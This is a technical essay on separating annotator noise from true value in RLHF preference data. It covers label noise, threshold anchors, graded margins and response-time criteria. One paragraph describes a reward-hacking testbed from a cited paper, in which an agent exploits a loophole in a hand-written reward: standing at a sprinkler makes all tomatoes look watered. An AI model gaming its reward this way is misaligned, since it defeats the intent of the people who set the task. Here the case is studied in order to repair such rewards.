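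In their experiments, each answer appeared in only one comparison, as is usual in RLHF. A large reward model labelled 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, once without noise and once with logistic noise at precision 1, which altered 33.6% of the labels. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could achieve by picking among up to 8,192 answers.

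For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward without noise and 95.1% with noise. A curve based on ln M fit the noisy results just as well, at 95.4%, so those results don't distinguish the predicted formula from this alternative. These percentages measure how well the curves fit, so they don't show how much the noise reduced the reward.

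*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests how label noise affects a method that uses comparisons to learn a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward. In the test, an agent should water tomatoes in a small grid world, but the hand-written reward has a loophole because all the tomatoes look watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler. The method performed as well at a label temperature (one divided by precision) of 1.1 as at 1, but worse at 2.

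The smaller change, from a temperature of 1 to 1.1, was a very mild test. If the simulated annotator labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, it still does so 88% of the time at 1.1. At a temperature of 2, its accuracy on that pair falls to 75%, and a majority vote would need nine labels instead of three to be right at least 95% of the time.

A mismatch in reward scale may have contributed to the worse result, along with the lost information. The method's standard training objective assumes a temperature of 1, so labels given at a temperature of 2 look like labels given at a temperature of 1 for rewards half as large. The hand-written reward keeps its original scale, so the correction has to shrink the parts that were already right as well as repair the part that was wrong.

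## Measurements that separate noise from value

If precision can differ from pair to pair, choices alone can't show whether an even split means that two answers are equally good or that the annotator usually misses the difference. The researcher needs another kind of measurement, and each kind requires its own assumption.

### Asking the same question again

Suppose an annotator picks the better of two answers 73% of the time. The gap in value between the answers could be 1 with a precision of 1, or 2 with a precision of 0.5. The standard error of the log odds is 0.23 after 100 repetitions and 0.023 after 10,000. By then, the researcher knows that precision multiplied by the gap is very close to 1, but both combinations still fit the data.

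Xing shows this with the Fisher information matrix for one label when gap and precision are both unknown. The diagonal entries are p(1 − p) × precision² for the gap and p(1 − p) × gap² for the precision. Both off-diagonal entries are p(1 − p) × precision × gap. Apart from a common factor, the determinant is

precision² × gap² − (precision × gap)² = 0

A matrix with a determinant of zero has no inverse, so the researcher can't get separate standard errors for gap and precision. Repeating the question n times multiplies every entry by n, so the determinant stays at zero.

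Repeating a comparison reveals more if the researcher changes the conditions. Suppose an annotator picks the sounder of two medical answers 55% of the time after a quick read and 73% of the time after half an hour with reference books. The log odds rise from 0.2 to 1. If the difference in value between the answers hasn't changed, the annotator's precision is five times as high, and the nearly even split after the quick read came from a difference the annotator had been missing. If the rate stays near 50% however much help the annotator gets, it becomes more plausible that they value the answers almost equally. This assumes that the extra time improves the annotator's perception of the answers without changing what they value, which is doubtful for people who form their preferences while thinking about the question.

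### Pairs with a known gap

If the researcher knows a pair's reward gap in advance, they can divide the log odds of the person's choices by the gap to get the precision. With a gap of 2 and a precision of 1, 100 answers give an estimate of the precision with a standard error of 0.15. The researcher can then use that estimate to infer the reward gaps of other pairs. For example, if the precision is 0.5, a choice rate of 62% implies a gap of 1.

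The experiment with rotated bars allows this calculation because the experimenter set the differences, from zero to three steps. Xing fitted a logistic curve to each of the 25 participants' data and found precisions from 0.45 to 2.70 per step, with 1.14 for the pooled data. At a difference of one step, the least precise participant would pick the right bar 61% of the time and the most precise 94%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of attention, effort and eyesight on these figures.

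This method needs pairs with a known reward gap, and nobody can set the gap between two poems. A developer who plants a factual error in an answer knows which version is better, but not how much the error matters to the annotator. Sums of money have known differences, but someone who never confuses €5 with €10 may still be guessing about poems. The method assumes that annotators are as precise on other pairs as they are on the known ones. If they are only half as precise about poems, the researcher will infer gaps half as large as the true ones.

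### Two quality thresholds

Annotators can also judge each answer separately against fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "good". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* calls these judgements anchors. Its model is Thurstone's general law with uncorrelated errors, so each answer's value in a given judgement is drawn from a normal distribution with that answer's own mean r and spread s. Comparisons alone can't determine the means and spreads, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number, doesn't change any choice rate.

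With two thresholds, the researcher also observes how often each answer passes each of them:

chance of passing a threshold = Φ((r − threshold) / s)

Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that correspond to the pass rates for the lower and upper thresholds. These give two equations for two unknowns, and the preprint solves them:

s = (upper threshold − lower threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = lower threshold + s × z₁

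Here are two answers judged against thresholds at 0 and 1.

| | Passes lower threshold | Passes upper threshold | z₁ | z₂ | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer Q | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The answers are equally good on average, but judgements of Q are twice as noisy. One threshold would not be enough to separate the mean from the spread, since passing the lower one 84% of the time fits a mean of 1 with a spread of 1 just as well as a mean of 2 with a spread of 2. With two thresholds, we can solve for both without the comparisons, which only add data.

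The thresholds must not be too close together. If they were at 0 and 0.1, answer P would pass them 84.1% and 81.6% of the time. Overestimating the second rate by one percentage point would then raise the estimated spread from 1 to 1.6. With thresholds at 0 and 1, the same error would raise it only to 1.03. Very high or very low thresholds are also uninformative, because nearly every answer gets the same label.

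The thresholds also have to be the same for every annotator. If annotators differ in strictness, so that each person's two thresholds move up or down together with a standard deviation of 1, the calculation would give answer P a spread of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, because it counts differences in strictness as noise about the answer. Strictness doesn't affect comparisons, so the researcher can check for this error by comparing predicted and actual win rates. For two answers with true spreads of 1 and a gap of 1, the predicted win rate from the anchors would be 69% for the better answer, and the actual rate would be 76%.

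In the preprint's simulations, the model with anchors recovered both means and spreads, while models trained only on preferences did not. Its tests on real comparisons are harder to interpret because the datasets had no threshold judgements. The researchers created these by scoring answers with an existing reward model or language models acting as judges, then applying two cutoffs to the scores. After training on one dataset, MultiPref, the anchored models chose the better answer on RewardBench 78 to 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the same model without anchors and 72% for Bradley-Terry. On a second benchmark, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3% and one of the anchored models scored 58.2%.

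The baselines had no access to the external scores, so some or all of the gain could come from learning which answers a strong model rates highly rather than from separating noise from value. Machine scores also don't measure how much people's judgements of an answer vary, which the spread is supposed to describe.

### Graded answers

Annotation forms that offer "better" and "much better" collect something similar to two thresholds, but for the difference between answers. Suppose an annotator says "much better" when the gap, including noise, exceeds 1. With logistic noise:

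log odds of saying A is better at all = precision × gap

log odds of saying A is much better = precision × (gap − 1)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the precision.

| | Gap 1, precision 1 | Gap 2, precision 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Says A is better at all | 73% | 73% |
| Says A is much better | 50% | 62% |

Grades can distinguish these pairs when simple choices can't, but only if "much better" always means the same difference in value. An annotator may instead use "much better" to mean "better by more than my usual uncertainty about pairs like this". The cut-off then grows with the noise, so A gets "much better" 50% of the time in both cases and the grades no longer distinguish the pairs.

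Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, a preprint, build both interpretations into training. Each prompt has its own noise scale, which is one divided by precision, and each grade becomes a margin that the reward gap should exceed. The training score for a comparison is one of the following:

(gap − margin) / noise scale

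gap / noise scale − margin

The second version doesn't resolve the original ambiguity, because doubling both the gap and the noise scale doesn't change the score. For the first version, they prove that the scores determine a prompt's noise scale unless we can assign each answer a number so that the margin between any two answers is the difference between the two answers' numbers.

For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C, each by a margin of 1. If A beats C by a margin of 2, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three margins, and any noise scale is possible. If A beats C by a margin of only 1, no such numbers exist. Adding the scores around the loop then cancels the reward gaps but not the margins:

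score of A over B + score of B over C − score of A over C = −(1 + 1 − 1) / noise scale

If the sum is −0.5, the noise scale is 2.

As Khorasani and colleagues point out, this result doesn't justify their own estimates. The theorem takes the scores as given, but annotators supply only preferences and grades. Most prompts in the training data also have only one pair of answers, which isn't enough to identify a noise scale. The researchers therefore train a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. They fit it by comparing the margins with the implicit rewards of pilot models that had not trained on that prompt. The fitted scale may reflect uncertain annotators, unclear tasks or the pilots' own errors. Variation in answer length can also change it, so one version of the method divides each answer's implicit reward by its length.

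With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that version had a win rate against ordinary DPO of 68% on 400 test prompts and 65% on 800. A reward model judged the responses, and ties counted as partial wins. Because the version combines margins, noise scales and a length correction, these figures don't show how much the noise scales contributed.

### Why response times are informative

People usually answer easy questions faster than hard ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 1967 experiment in which people judged which of two numbers was larger, and a 1937 study of favourite colours, where the answer was a matter of taste. In the experiment with rotated bars, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

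Xing estimates that one response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, 350 times as much as the label carried. That is still very little, since identifying one of four equally common sizes would take 2 bits.

Response times are more useful when the same question is repeated. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that each time, one option has a momentary advantage equal to the reward gap plus that occasion's noise. The person chooses that option, and chooses faster when the advantage is larger. The researcher doesn't need to know how much faster, but the relationship between advantage and speed must be the same whichever option the person chooses.

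Under this assumption, the person values X at least as much as Y, on average, if for every time t

share of all trials that ended in X by time t ≥ share of all trials that ended in Y by time t

The same condition can be written as F_Y(t) ≤ F_X(t) × p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing X, F_X(t) is the share of X choices made by time t, and F_Y(t) is the share of Y choices made by then. If the inequality is strict at some t, the preference for X is strict.

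Suppose Ann and Ben each answer the same question 100 times, and both choose X 75 times.

| Time elapsed | Ann's choices of X | Ann's choices of Y | Ben's choices of X | Ben's choices of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| 4 seconds | 35 | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| 8 seconds | 62 | 21 | 55 | 25 |
| No limit | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |

For Ann, X is ahead at every time shown. If it is also ahead between those times, she prefers X. Ben chooses Y less often than X, but much faster. He may slightly favour X on most occasions and strongly favour Y on the rest, so he could prefer either one on average.

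The proof uses a standard formula for an average:

average advantage of X = total, over all sizes v above zero, of [chance that X's advantage exceeds v − chance that Y's advantage exceeds v]

Each response time corresponds to one size of advantage, and the choices made by that time are those where the advantage was at least that large. If X is ahead at every time, the difference in brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative either.

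The criterion can confirm a majority choice but never overturn it, because an option that loses most trials is behind in the final count. It is inconclusive for Ben, which is better than being wrong. It is also inconclusive for the gamble described earlier, where the person usually took the sure payment although the lottery was worth slightly more to them on average. The lottery's momentary advantage could reach 2.3 and the sure payment's only 0.83, so the very fastest choices would all be for the lottery, and the criterion would not confirm a preference for the sure payment.

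Despite this caution, the criterion always confirms the correct preference if the noise is actually symmetric and there is enough data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this remains true, for noise that can take any value, when unrelated random delays also affect response times. Occasional distraction is therefore not a serious problem, provided that it doesn't depend on which option the person is about to choose. Habits can be a serious problem, because if somebody quickly picks the shorter answer without reading either one, those choices count as strong preferences under the criterion.

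### Comparing gaps by speed

If researchers assume symmetric noise, they can also use response times to tell which of two pairs has the larger reward gap, even when the pairs differ in precision. For the two earlier descriptions of the 73% choice rate, suppose that a response takes 10 seconds divided by the momentary advantage.

| | Gap 1, precision 1 | Gap 2, precision 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better answer | 73% | 73% |
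| Time within which the fastest 37% of those choices occur | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The 37% is the chance of a wrong choice divided by the chance of a right one, 0.27/0.73. With symmetric noise, the better answer's advantage exceeds twice the gap as often as it falls below zero, in 27% of trials. So the response time at this percentile is always the time for an advantage of twice the gap, however wide the noise is. Comparing average response times isn't enough because the percentile depends on the choice rate.

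Researchers can use this to rank options that nobody has compared. If Z beats both X and Y, but the relevant response time is longer when Z is compared with X, Z's lead over X is smaller than its lead over Y, so X is better than Y. Majorities alone could not show that X is better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet applied these percentiles to data.

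If the noise is also the same for every pair, a researcher can use response times instead of assuming a particular shape for the noise. Suppose a person chooses X over Z 88% of the time and Y over Z 73% of the time. To predict the choice between X and Y, the researcher divides 0.5 by 0.73 to get 68%, then finds the time within which the fastest 68% of the choices of Y over Z occur, say 10 seconds. If 83% of the choices of X over Z also take at most 10 seconds, the person should choose X over Y 0.88 × 0.83 = 73% of the time. The logistic formula gives the same answer, but this method would also work for other symmetric noise distributions.

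### Does noise make people faster or slower?

In the example with two 73% pairs, the person answers faster about the noisier pair because noise counts as part of the momentary advantage, and wide noise often makes that advantage large. This is plausible for someone whose tastes fluctuate, but an annotator who can't find the flaw in a fluent answer is more likely to be slow.

Psychologists often describe decisions with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a limit in favour of one option. A larger reward gap makes evidence accumulate faster, and a flaw that is hard to see makes it accumulate more slowly. A gap of 2 that is half as visible can therefore produce the same choices and response times as a fully visible gap of 1, so timing these decisions would not separate value from visibility.

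Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their first criterion still identifies the preferred option when a drift-diffusion model generates the data. In this example, however, both pairs would have the same percentile time, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that their gaps were the same size.

Xing suggests that annotation projects can use response times to distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people fail to see, but the measurements with rotated bars don't establish this. They show that people answer faster when the difference between the bars is larger, but not what happens when the same difference is harder to see. An experiment could test this by blurring the bars without changing their angles.

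### Training reward models on response times

RLHF rarely asks one person the same question many times, so developers can't use criteria that need a whole distribution of response times for each pair. *ResponseRank* uses a single time per comparison. It assumes that, within a group of similar comparisons such as those by one annotator, faster answers indicate larger gaps. It then ranks the comparisons in each group by speed and trains a reward model to reproduce both the choices and the ranking. For a group with two comparisons, where g₁ is the gap between chosen and rejected answer in the faster one and g₂ is the gap in the slower one, training maximises

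e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

This equals 0.49 if the gaps are 2 and 1, and 0.22 if they are 1 and 2. Bradley-Terry training would treat both cases as equally good. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

With simulated response times, the method needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it, even though the simulated annotators differed in speed. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers ranked all annotators' times together. That matters for real projects because people differ in caution as well as reading speed, and someone who waits for strong evidence before answering will look as if they have weak preferences.

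Real response times were much less useful. MultiPref contains judgements by 227 crowdworkers, with four judgements per pair of answers. The researchers ranked times within each annotator and grouped the comparisons by text length, but the resulting reward models performed poorly. The researchers suggest the annotation process may be the reason, because workers also graded the strength of their preferences, rated separate qualities and wrote justifications, which added to the recorded time.

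They also tried two other signals of strength on the same data. Ranking comparisons by the annotators' own grades, "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which was not statistically significant. Ranking them by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points. But measuring agreement is another way of repeating a comparison. Four annotators will split over a near-tie and also over a large difference that most of them can't see, so a better benchmark score doesn't mean the model can tell these cases apart.

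Even with a simpler annotation form, response times would still include reading time. This matters little when a researcher compares the times of X choices and Y choices for the same pair, because the text is the same whichever answer wins. Across pairs, it can make a strong preference between two long essays look weaker than a mild preference between two short jokes. The rotated bars avoided this problem because there was nothing to read, and they also had a right answer. It is still unknown how closely response times follow the strength of people's preferences between long texts.
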